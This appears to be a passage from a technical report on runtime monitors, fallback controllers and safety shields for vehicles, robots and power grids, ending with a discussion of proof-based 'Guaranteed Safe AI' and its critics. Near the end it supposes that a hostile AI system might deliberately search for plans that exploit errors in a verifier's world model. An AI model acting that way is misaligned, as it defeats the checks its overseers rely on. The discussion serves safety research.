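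The monitors described so far give a yes or no answer. But a few noisy readings may not be enough to determine whether a vehicle started in a verified state or whether one of its fins has jammed. A monitor can then report a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) shows how to combine these estimates into one figure for the whole guarantee.

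Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down which combination of them is sufficient for safety. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded data. For a calibrated monitor, the assumption holds on 80% of the occasions when the monitor reports 80%. Finally, they combine the monitors according to the logical formula. If safety requires two assumptions A₁ and A₂ to hold together, the simplest rule multiplies the confidences:

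M = M₁ × M₂

If two monitors output confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 that their respective assumptions hold, multiplying them gives a probability of 0.72 that both hold. This is exact if both monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. If the assumptions are not independent, the true probability can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. It is higher than 0.72 when the assumptions tend to fail together, for instance because of rain, so the product is too cautious in that case.

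For redundant parts, the effect is the opposite. If only one of two sensors needs to work, assuming independence gives a confidence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. But if the weaker sensor always fails when the better one does, because the same rain disables both, the true figure is 0.9. A designer who assumes independence then underestimates the risk of failure by a factor of five.

Ruchkin and colleagues also limit how wrong the product can be. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, and let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of their outputs. The average calibration error of the product is at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

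s₁s₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, the limit is 0.19, which is loose for a safety decision. The limit also requires that the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence, that the combined confidence adds no information about an assumption beyond what that assumption's monitor provides, and that knowing the combined confidence does not make the monitors' outputs more variable. Ruchkin and colleagues say the last condition is hard to prove but held in all their experiments.

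A system can stay safe after an assumption fails, so confidence in the assumptions is not quite the same as confidence in safety. The combined confidence in the assumptions predicts danger well only if failed assumptions usually lead to system failures. In the two case studies, the system stayed safe in 18% and 6% of the cases in which the assumptions failed.

Both studies used simulated vehicles with neural network controllers. In the first, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps by first gathering speed on the opposite slope. One monitor estimates whether the starting position and the sensor noise were in the verified range. The other tests whether the last six observations fit the model, which uses the gentler of two possible hills. The team recorded 2,002 runs. In the second study, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for 30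 seconds. One monitor estimates whether its position and heading are in the verified range, and the other checks for behaviour that does not fit the model. In a third of the 194 runs, a fin could jam and limit the vehicle's turns.

The table gives two results for each method of predicting whether the vehicle would stay safe. The ranking score is the probability that the monitor is more confident at a randomly chosen moment with a safe outcome than at one with an unsafe outcome, so random guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average difference between the reported confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

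| | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the verified range | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Monitor of the model's fit | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Formula fitted to joint data | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

The product is clearly better than either monitor alone on the car, but hardly better than the first monitor on the underwater vehicle. The fitted formula has a small advantage on the underwater vehicle, but engineers need recordings of both monitors together to build it. With the product, separate teams can develop and calibrate their monitors independently.

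The product was also sometimes overconfident. When Ruchkin and colleagues sorted its outputs into ten ranges, its confidence in the worst range exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in both studies. They recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence, which removed the problem for the underwater vehicle but left it almost unchanged for the car. The car's second monitor became more cautious on average, but less cautious when its output was at least 90%, where overconfidence is most dangerous. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest that such a figure may serve better as an early warning than as the final test of safety.

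### Auditing a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate offers another way to monitor the system, because it reduces the whole state to one number, B. In the probabilistic version, B must never be negative, must be at least 1 at every unsafe state, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most the starting value of B. When a neural network supplies B, or when the plant has changed since training, B may increase on average without anyone knowing.

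*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this condition while the system runs, without a model of the plant. At each step, the monitor measures δ, the change in B, and calculates the factor 1 + λδ. λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts to δ, and the monitor must choose it before measuring δ. The evidence against the certificate starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by the new factor at every step. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

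The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin. If the certificate is valid, δ is zero or negative on average, so no bet is better than fair and the gambler can't expect to end with more than one coin, even by choosing when to stop. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 coins, and this happens with probability p, the expected final amount is at least 20p. That amount cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. When the certificate is valid, the evidence therefore has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 during a run, however often the monitor checks. The argument requires that the evidence never becomes negative, which Cao and colleagues ensure by keeping λ at or below 1/B, since B can fall by at most its present value.

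For example, suppose λ = 2 and B rises by 0.1 at every step. Suppose also that B can never fall by more than 0.5 in one step, which keeps the evidence from becoming negative. The evidence is multiplied by 1.2 at each step, reaching 18.5 after 16 steps and 22.2 after 17, so the alarm comes at step 17. But B reaches 1 by step 10 at the latest, so the system may already be in an unsafe state before the alarm. The test limits false alarms but does not guarantee that a true alarm comes in time.

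The choice of λ strongly affects the delay. With λ = 1/B, the evidence is the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.02, the alarm comes when B reaches 0.4, which takes four steps of 0.1. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm does not come until B reaches 2. Cao and colleagues therefore prefer an adaptive rule, which raises λ when B has mostly risen in recent steps and sets it to zero when B has mostly fallen, so that the monitor loses no evidence while B falls.

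The two rules were compared on simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. On a system with a valid certificate and α = 5%, the false alarm rate at the worst starting state was 0.9% with the adaptive rule and 4.8% with λ = 1/B. On a second system with a valid certificate, neither rule raised an alarm. In a third experiment, a disturbance added to the second system from step 100 invalidated its certificate. The alarm rate then exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states with the adaptive rule, but for only 18% with λ = 1/B.

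The disturbed system stayed in its safe region in every run. Its alarms were correct, because the certificate had become invalid, but stopping the system at each alarm would have prevented no harm. By contrast, a system with an incorrectly learned certificate became unsafe in 43% of runs, and stopping it at the alarm reduced this only to 23%.

Engineers can also change the threshold during a run. Starting above 1/α and lowering the threshold to 1/α by the end suppresses alarms from brief disturbances at the start. The monitor reacts sooner if the threshold starts below 1/α, but its false alarm rate can then exceed α.

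Cao and colleagues used an impatient monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The team added faults that rotated the arm's commands or pushed its hand, and made the arm lock its joints when the monitor raised an alarm. This stop reduced the number of faulty runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 83 to 19 out of 180. Evaluating the barrier and updating the evidence took an average of 0.43 ms per step, less than 1% of the 50 ms between commands.

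The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the faulty runs, so at least 54 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace. These alarms did little harm, because the arm completed its task in only 12 of the faulty runs even without the stop, and in 10 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault. By the calculation used for the driverless car, this result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 10%. The theoretical limit on the false alarm rate of this impatient monitor is about 27%. With a constant threshold, which keeps the limit at 10%, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs, and with a patient threshold it did so in 65.

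These limits apply to a single run, and the evidence resets to 1 at the start of the next. A vehicle that makes 1,000 trips with α = 5% could have 50 false alarms on average. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 1,000 trips below 5%, the threshold would have to rise from 20 to 20,000. In the example with factors of 1.2, the alarm would then come after 55 steps instead of 17.

### How often does a driving program stay within its model?

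A monitor can also measure, before deployment, how much of a system's behaviour a proof covers. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) did this for the part of Autoware that calculates steering and acceleration to follow a planned path. Autoware is an open-source driving program that developers also use in real vehicles.

The plant model is a slightly modified version of the one that Bohrer and colleagues verified for ground robots. It lets the controller choose any steering and acceleration, provided that the target point on the path lies close to the arc that the steering would produce and the car has enough room to reach the target speed. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that the car stays within a set distance of that arc, and that from any state it reaches with the target still ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings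 it to the target at a suitable speed.

Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which models the vehicle's physics in more detail. Afterwards, a program checked the recordings, dividing them into stretches that each ended when the car reached or passed its first target point. The table shows the results for a permitted error of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

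| | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A later condition violated, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A later condition violated, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The car therefore met all the monitored conditions in roughly four fifths of the stretches. In those stretches it always reached the target, at every permitted error that Ishii tried. The proof does not guarantee this experimental result, because it shows only that suitable accelerations exist, not that Autoware would choose them. When the starting conditions held but a later one failed, the car missed its target in 84% of cases in the simple simulator and 90% in AWSIM.

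Stricter conditions reduced coverage considerably. With a permitted position error of 0.05 m, the car met all conditions and reached the target in 63.9% of stretches in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. A project that reports coverage of about 80% therefore also has to state the permitted error.

The figures may be too favorable, because Ishii left out 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recording after planning or control failed. The stretches could also overlap, so they are not independent tests. Since the program checked them only afterwards, the study does not show how far ahead of a missed target the alarm would have come. Ishii considers the checks light enough to run while the car drives, but has not yet used them to intervene. The proof does not cover collisions with other vehicles.

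### What monitors miss

A model monitor can miss a fault that affects every measurement equally. Suppose the car's distance sensor always overstates the gap by 2 m. The measured gap still shrinks exactly as fast as the car moves, so each pair of readings fits the model, and the car brakes 2 m late without raising an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer exclude this case by assuming that sensor errors stay within a known bound. Engineers need a second, independent measurement to check that assumption. A monitor also cannot check a quantity that nobody measures, such as the output of small rooftop solar systems before the Iberian blackout.

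Other faults have no effect until the system enters a particular mode. A car can drive on a wet road for an hour and pass every check, because its brakes affect the measurements only when it uses them. A brief brake test at a gap of 80 m would reveal the weakness while 50 m is still enough to stop. In South Australia, a monitor could have detected the turbines' unknown dip counter only when the wind farms began to cut their output, because until then they behaved as their models predicted. But testing for such counters by causing repeated voltage dips on a working grid would be risky.

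A monitor that discards its evidence too often can miss slow drift. Suppose a barrier function rises by only 0.002 per step, again with λ = 2. Over a run of 400 steps, the evidence grows to 4.9, far below the threshold of 20. If the monitor resets the evidence to 1 before each run, it will never raise an alarm, even if the same rise occurs every day. If it carried the evidence over, it would reach the threshold during the second run. But a monitor with a long memory can also take longer to detect a sudden change, since old evidence in favour of the model may mask it. The adaptive rule of Cao and colleagues discounts older changes for this reason.

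Even a correct alarm may come too late. In some of the robot arm's faulty runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, and operators who see many false alarms may start to ignore alarms or switch the monitor off.

Some assumptions therefore need monitoring before a disturbance makes them matter. In the low-inertia grid example, customers begin to lose power about 1.8 seconds after a power station fails, so an alarm triggered by the frequency falling too fast would leave almost no time to act. Operators would have to estimate the inertia continuously during normal operation and add reserves or reduce the largest possible loss as soon as the estimate fell below the 3.75 s that the proof requires.

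## What can be done once the model is known to be wrong?

After an alarm, the proof no longer shows that the system is safe, but the car is still moving and the grid still has to supply power. A fallback controller can take over within a fraction of a second. Operators can restrict the system to conditions in which the proof still holds, for instance by lowering a speed limit, but they need to estimate how far the system has changed. Engineers can also correct the model to match the changed system and prove the controller safe again. One failure may require all three in turn, because a new proof takes too long to protect a car that is already moving.

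### The Simplex architecture

Many fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network, normally controls the plant. When necessary, a decision module switches to a simpler safety controller that has been proved safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

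The safety controller has to take over while the car still has room to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition using a set of recoverable states. None of these states is unsafe, and from any of them the safety controller can keep the system in the set forever. If the car's safety controller brakes fully, the recoverable states are those with a gap of at least v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is its deceleration under full braking.

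The decision module has to switch before the system leaves this set. But it checks only at intervals, and Borquez (2026) explains in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* that between checks the system may cross the set's boundary, even if the model is perfect. Designers often prevent this by shrinking the set by the largest change possible in one interval. Borquez's method instead computes every state from which the system could cross the boundary within one interval, and switches as soon as the system reaches one of them.

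A fallback can keep the system moving instead of stopping it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which uses a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep aircraft from flying into the ground. The aircraft still needs enough height to complete the manoeuvre, and how much depends on its speed and how sharply it can actually pull up.

### The time budget for a handover

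Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s on a wet road, where its brakes can slow it at only 4 m/s². If detecting the problem and switching to the fallback take 0.5 s, the car covers 10 m before it starts braking. Braking takes another 50 m, so the gap must be at least 60 m when the problem begins. In general, the required gap is vt + v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed, t is the delay and a is the actual deceleration.

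A designer who still assumes braking at 6 m/s² would calculate 43.3 m. If the problem begins at that distance, the fallback takes over 33.3 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at 11.5 m/s, as in the earlier wet-road example. The decision module would switch as designed, because a car at 33.3 m is recoverable in the model. But a handover is safe only if the real plant can recover from its state at the moment of switching.

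The 60 m figure also holds only if the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the high-performance controller is accelerating at 2 m/s², the car reaches 21 m/s before the handover and needs 65.4 m in total. Halving the delay would save about 5 m, while braking at 5 m/s² instead of 4 would save 10 m. At this speed, an accurate estimate of the braking deceleration therefore matters more than a faster alarm.

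### The fallback depends on a plant model too

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. The safety controller can replace a neural network's bad command, but if the brakes are weak, it has to use them too. Ariane 5's backup unit was similarly useless because it ran the same software on the same flight.

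Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how much this matters on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They used a model that leaves out wheel slip and actuator delays to compute the states from which two simple path-following controllers, the fallbacks, could recover. While the robot drives, the decision module predicts where the current command will take it and switches to a fallback if neither could recover from there. To provoke switches, the team injected faults into the main controller. In simulation, they did this by reversing its turning commands.

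The table shows the robot's largest deviation from its path for different prediction times. In the simulation with wheel slip, the robot drove in a circle using one fallback controller at a time.

| Prediction time | Simulation with the proof's model | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
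| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Predicting one control period (0.05 s) ahead was enough in 4,000 runs with the model used in the proof, but the real robot strayed more than 11 m with the same setting. When predicting 0.5 s ahead, the robot stayed within the limit with either fallback controller alone, but exceeded it three times when the system could switch between them. Only 0.75 s worked in every configuration. The robot made 70 handovers at that setting without a violation, but by the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4% per handover.

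The longer prediction time makes the system switch earlier, which gives it a margin for effects missing from the model. But the team found 0.75 s by experiment, so the proof does not show that it is enough on another surface or with worn tyres. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip, delays and acceleration limits to the verified model instead. In their final test, a neural network steered the robot around an urban track with a prediction time of 0.6 s. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run.

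Their system returns control to the main controller once the robot is close to its path again. This makes sense if that controller had a temporary fault. But if an assumption about the plant no longer holds, the main controller would run into the same problem again, so the fallback should stay in charge until someone has restricted the operation or corrected the model.

### Restricting what the system may do

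Suppose the car's sensors can detect an obstacle 45 m ahead. With a delay of 0.5 s and a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², it can safely drive at up to 20.4 m/s (74 km/h). If a brake test shows that only 4 m/s² is available, lowering the limit to 17.1 m/s (61 km/h) makes the car safe again and lets it continue its journey, which is often better than stopping on a busy road.

The new speed limit is safe only if the new estimate of the car's braking isn't too high. If the brakes actually deliver 3 m/s², 17.1 m/s is still too fast, and the car would have to slow to 15 m/s (54 km/h). Slowing down takes time, so a restriction works best when engineers detect the drift before it becomes dangerous. The restriction also has to limit something that affects the danger from the fault. A lower speed limit doesn't help the car avoid an obstacle that its sensor can't detect at any distance.

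### Updating a safety shield

A safety shield checks each command from a controller against a plant model and replaces any that would be unsafe in that model. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the plant changes but the shield doesn't.

In the simulation, a vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. A neural network chose the vehicle's driving or braking force and its rate of turn. The shield required the distance to each obstacle to be at least the braking distance mv²/(2F), where m is the mass, F the maximum braking force and v the speed towards the obstacle. If the network's command would break this rule, the shield substituted the closest permitted command.

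The team trained five versions of the network with a mass of 1 and maximum braking and driving forces of 2. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and each of the two forces from 0.5 to 3.5, and ran each network 100 times per setting. When the shield kept its old values, collisions occurred mainly at low braking forces and high masses, as the formula predicts. With a braking force of 0.5, the vehicle needs four times the distance the old shield calculates, and with a mass of 1.6 it needs 60% more.

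Once the shield used the new values, there were no collisions at any setting. Weaker brakes made the shield intervene more often, because the vehicle had to keep further from obstacles. With stronger brakes, the vehicle had more freedom and reached its goal more often. A higher driving force slightly reduced performance after the update, but retraining the network or briefly fine-tuning it improved the results. At the other settings, further training made little difference, which Stolz and colleagues attribute partly to the simplicity of the vehicle. The number of interventions was a poor measure of performance, since a lighter vehicle triggered more interventions but performed about as well or better.

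The experiment is good evidence that an outdated shield can be dangerous, but it makes the repair look easier than it would be on a real machine. The change was known, so the shield received the exact new mass and forces. These values also stayed fixed during each run, so the experiment did not test brakes that weaken when the vehicle is already close to an obstacle. In that case, the updated shield might correctly calculate that no safe command is left.

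Stolz and colleagues propose linking the shield to the other design models, so that a change to any of them automatically updates the shield. This would work well for a planned redesign, such as a heavier battery. It would not detect unmeasured wear, or equipment settings that differ from otherwise consistent records, as in NERC's survey.

### A shield that learns unknown parameters

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the shield estimate some properties of the plant during operation. The proof uses symbols for the limits on these properties, so engineers complete it once and the shield fills in better numbers later.

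One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration, and θ and φ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is B, the shield can rely on a deceleration of at least

θ_low × B − φ_high,

where θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high an upper bound on φ. For a car with B = 6 m/s², the shield might start with θ_low = 0.75 and φ_high = 0.5. It can then rely on 4 m/s² and requires 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements later justify bounds of 0.95 and 0.2, it can rely on 5.5 m/s² and requires only 36.4 m.

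Measurements contain noise, so every new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The shield has a safety budget, for example a total failure probability of one in a million, and each new bound uses up some of it. Averaging measurements allows a smaller margin for the same probability of error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², a bound with a one-in-a-million chance of error needs a margin of 0.95 m/s² after one measurement but only 0.095 m/s² after 100. The learning program must choose which measurements to average without seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones, which would make the stated probability invalid.

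The unknown can also be a function, such as the effect of the track's slope at each position. The designer then has to state how quickly the function can change. If the effect changes by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre, a measurement taken 50 m away is still useful, but the shield has to add 0.5 m/s² to it.

Experts therefore have to specify a lot beforehand, including the form of the equations, the starting bounds, the size and distribution of the sensor noise, the permitted control actions and an invariant. The framework turns this specification into statements that someone must prove in KeYmaera X. The software proved 27 of the 32 statements from the case studies with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

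The table compares learned controllers on simulated tasks. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a row. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, no shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 5.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 103 |
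| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | −5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 987 |

Controllers with either kind of shield never crashed during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered much of the performance lost with the fixed one. In the bridge task, the fixed shield prevented the robot from learning to cross, while the adaptive one let it learn to switch on its lamp and search along the river.

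These results concern plants that are unknown but constant. The bounds on θ and φ can only become tighter, so if the brakes wear after the shield has raised its lower bound on θ to 0.95, it will keep relying on 5.5 m/s². Engineers could reset the bounds to their cautious starting values every morning, but the shield would then need a new safety budget each day. With a budget of one in ten million per day, the total over ten years would be about 0.04%. Even then, the starting values would have to cover the worn brakes, and the brakes would have to stay constant during the day.

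### Can a system renew its proof while it runs?

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair a barrier certificate when a new obstacle appears. They draw a box around the obstacle and leave the certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they recalculate only the last layer of the certificate's neural network, by solving a linear program. If that fails, they also adjust the controller inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both the certificate and the controller there. Finally, they check that the system can't become unsafe as it crosses between the old and new regions.

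Every repair succeeded on four small simulated systems with up to five new obstacles each. Most of the reported repairs took between 11 and 86 seconds, but the slowest, the first repair for a pendulum, took 932 seconds. Retraining the whole system for the first obstacle took 1,114 to 1,516 seconds in the cases where it worked, and with more than one obstacle it usually failed to finish within two hours. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers' average performance was 16.2% below that of the original controllers.

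A car at 20 m/s travels more than 200 m during the fastest of these repairs, so it would still need a fallback in the meantime. The method also assumes the plant's equations have not changed. A new obstacle affects only a small region, but weaker brakes change how the car moves everywhere, so repairing the certificate locally would not be enough.

Other work deals with changes in the equations. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that computes the set of dangerous states on the robot itself, fast enough to recompute them as estimates of the disturbances change. The solver has yet to be tested on a robot whose disturbances shift during a mission. *LBA-CBF* (2026) proposes a safety filter that evaluates its safety condition under several candidate models when the robot can't observe which one applies. A survey, *Temporal logics and formal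 synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), calls adapting to change without losing provable guarantees one of the central open challenges. It also warns that by the time a robot reacts, there may be no plan left that provably meets its requirements.

Faster computation solves only part of the problem, because the new proof also needs new data about the plant. Even a model with a single fitted range needs the 299 tests calculated earlier for 99% coverage at 95% confidence. A computer may renew the proof in a minute, but a car can't make 299 emergency stops during an ordinary trip. Until enough data are available, the proof has to use cautious bounds, and the car has to drive more slowly or keep a larger gap.

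### What can a grid fall back on?

A car can usually stop, but shutting down a power grid causes a blackout, and restarting it can take many hours. Grid operators therefore have to keep it running on whatever model they still trust. They can disconnect some customers (load shedding), split the grid into separate parts (islanding) or reduce the power flowing between regions.

Load shedding is the usual emergency response to falling frequency. When a grid loses generation, relays disconnect groups of customers until demand matches supply again. This handover must also happen within a limited time. Suppose relays act at 49 Hz and need 0.3 s to disconnect customers, while power stations shut down at 47.5 Hz to protect their equipment. The frequency can then fall no faster than 1.5/0.3 = 5 Hz/s. If a 50 Hz grid loses 25% of its power, the swing equation gives a rate of 12.5/(2H), where H is the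 inertia constant, so the scheme works only if H is at least 1.25 s. With H = 1 s, the frequency would reach 47.1 Hz before the first customers were disconnected.

Load shedding can also make the problem worse if the voltage is already too high, as in the Iberian blackout. Rooftop solar can reduce or even reverse the benefit of disconnecting a district. If a district uses 100 MW but produces 70 MW on its own roofs, disconnecting it relieves the grid by only 30 MW. At noon it might produce 120 MW, and disconnecting it would then remove 20 MW of supply from the grid. Disconnecting a data centre that has already switched to its own generators gives no relief, although the emergency plan may still include its demand in the load to be shed.

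Islanding can stop a disturbance from spreading, but each island has fewer generators to absorb the next disturbance. Suppose a region has 1,500 MW of its own running capacity with H = 3 s and imports 500 MW. If the connection opens, the region's frequency initially falls at 2.8 Hz/s. The same loss in a 30,000 MW grid with the same H would cause a fall of only 0.14 Hz/s. Islanding therefore works best along lines that carry little power at the time, unlike South Australia's overloaded line to Victoria in 2016. An exporting region suddenly has too much power when the connection opens. Grid-following inverters may also lose synchronism in an island with few other sources.

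Grid operators can reduce transfer limits when a stability certificate no longer holds. In the earlier example of two inverters joined by a line with b = 10, a voltage droop gain of 1.1 does not meet the stability condition when the angle across the line is 23°, but does at 17°. Since the power on the line is proportional to the sine of the angle, operators could restore the certificate by cutting the flow by about 25%. They can do this without access to the inverters' software, so it is useful while the owners correct the settings.

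When operators lower the limit on power flows between regions, the importing region has to produce more power itself or shed load. Lower flows can also raise the voltage, as they did in Spain before the Iberian blackout. Lower limits are therefore safer when operators set them hours ahead, while there is still time to start generators that can absorb the extra reactive power.

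## What does the gap mean for proposals to make AI safe by proof?

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI systems safe by verifying them the way engineers verify a braking controller. The AI system takes the place of the controller, and everything it can affect takes the place of the plant. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes this family of approaches and its main difficulties. Instead of a plant model, these approaches use a world model, which may have to describe a power grid, a human body or an economy.

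### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for instance by capping the probability that someone gets hurt. The verifier checks whether the AI system, or a single plan it proposes, meets the specification in the world model. It produces either a proof that the specification is met or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. A plan that fails the check is not carried out, much as a safety shield blocks an unsafe command. The check doesn't require understanding how the AI system arrived at the plan, so the system can be a neural network too large to verify.

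Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide strong enough assurance. In one of their examples, an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure, but people then start to drive more aggressively around such cars, so its record is no longer a good guide to its safety. The same change would undermine a proof whose world model assumes the old driving style. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such changes and advise designers to assume that powerful AI will itself create new situations.

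Under their definition, the world model should therefore cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many outcomes. On their six-level scale, a learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be correct simplifications of physical laws rank higher still. They place hand-written models of well-understood settings, such as those used for aircraft controllers, in the top two levels. That seems generous, since the racing car that hit the hallway walls also had a hand-written model, which left out reflections.

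### What if the world model is wrong?

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to express two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty assigns a probability to each possibility. If the road has a 90% chance of being dry and a 10% chance of being wet, a car travelling at 20 m/s that starts braking 33.3 m from the obstacle has a 10% chance of hitting it. Knightian uncertainty lists the possibilities without probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all, so the car has to allow the 50 m it needs to stop on a wet road. They suggest using Knightian uncertainty for human behaviour, which probably no readable model can predict accurately.

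Neither treatment covers a possibility that nobody has included. Suppose a grid operator gives equal probability to two theories about a wind turbine: that it rides through 99% of voltage dips, or only 90%. After 50 dips on separate days without a failure, the first theory has a probability of more than 99%. But neither theory allows for a counter like the one that made South Australia's turbines cut their output after several dips in a row. If this turbine has such a counter, the operator would be almost certain of a model that fails when a storm causes repeated dips.

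For remaining errors, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This holds if ε limits the chance of a model error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. A controller that acts every 0.05 s takes 72,000 steps in an hour, so ε can be at most about one in 7 million for a 99% chance of a safe hour. By the 3/n rule, supporting that bound on ε requires about 21 million independent steps without a model error, or roughly 300 hours of operation. But 300 hours without an accident would support the same 99% claim without a proof.

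The proof is worth more when engineers can reuse the evidence behind it. Measurements from those 300 hours can support proofs for many different controllers, as long as each one keeps the plant within the measured conditions. Well-tested physics can also justify a smaller ε than the new measurements could alone.

A powerful planner can make the bound misleading. If one in 1,000 plans that pass the verifier is dangerous because of an error in the world model, a plan chosen from them at random has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. But a system that searches for the best score may favour the plans for which the model is too optimistic, as the optimiser did when it chose unstable gains for the robot arm. A hostile AI system might look for such plans deliberately.

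Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, suggests as a remedy in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the verifier also demand proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI system can then only deliver that solution or decline. A weaker version limits the number of acceptable solutions. If one plan in a million is dangerous and the specification leaves 1,024 to choose from, the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most about 0.1%. Most control problems have far more than 1,024 acceptable solutions. Ammann also excludes AI systems that could discover new physical principles by computation alone, since they might exploit effects missing from every world model.

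Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor to look for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup system to take over if it finds any. Operators could approve an AI system for a limited time, after which it would stop or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. As with other fallbacks, the backup has to work on the real plant. It is harder to design a backup for a message that a million people have already read than for a car, which can brake.

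### Does a useful bound need an exact model?

Andrew Dickson gives the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

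Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. To determine whether a new virus is harmful, a verifier would need to simulate the virus and an entire human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Even a perfect simulator would need measurements of the body's starting state, and a multi-year project at Google mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

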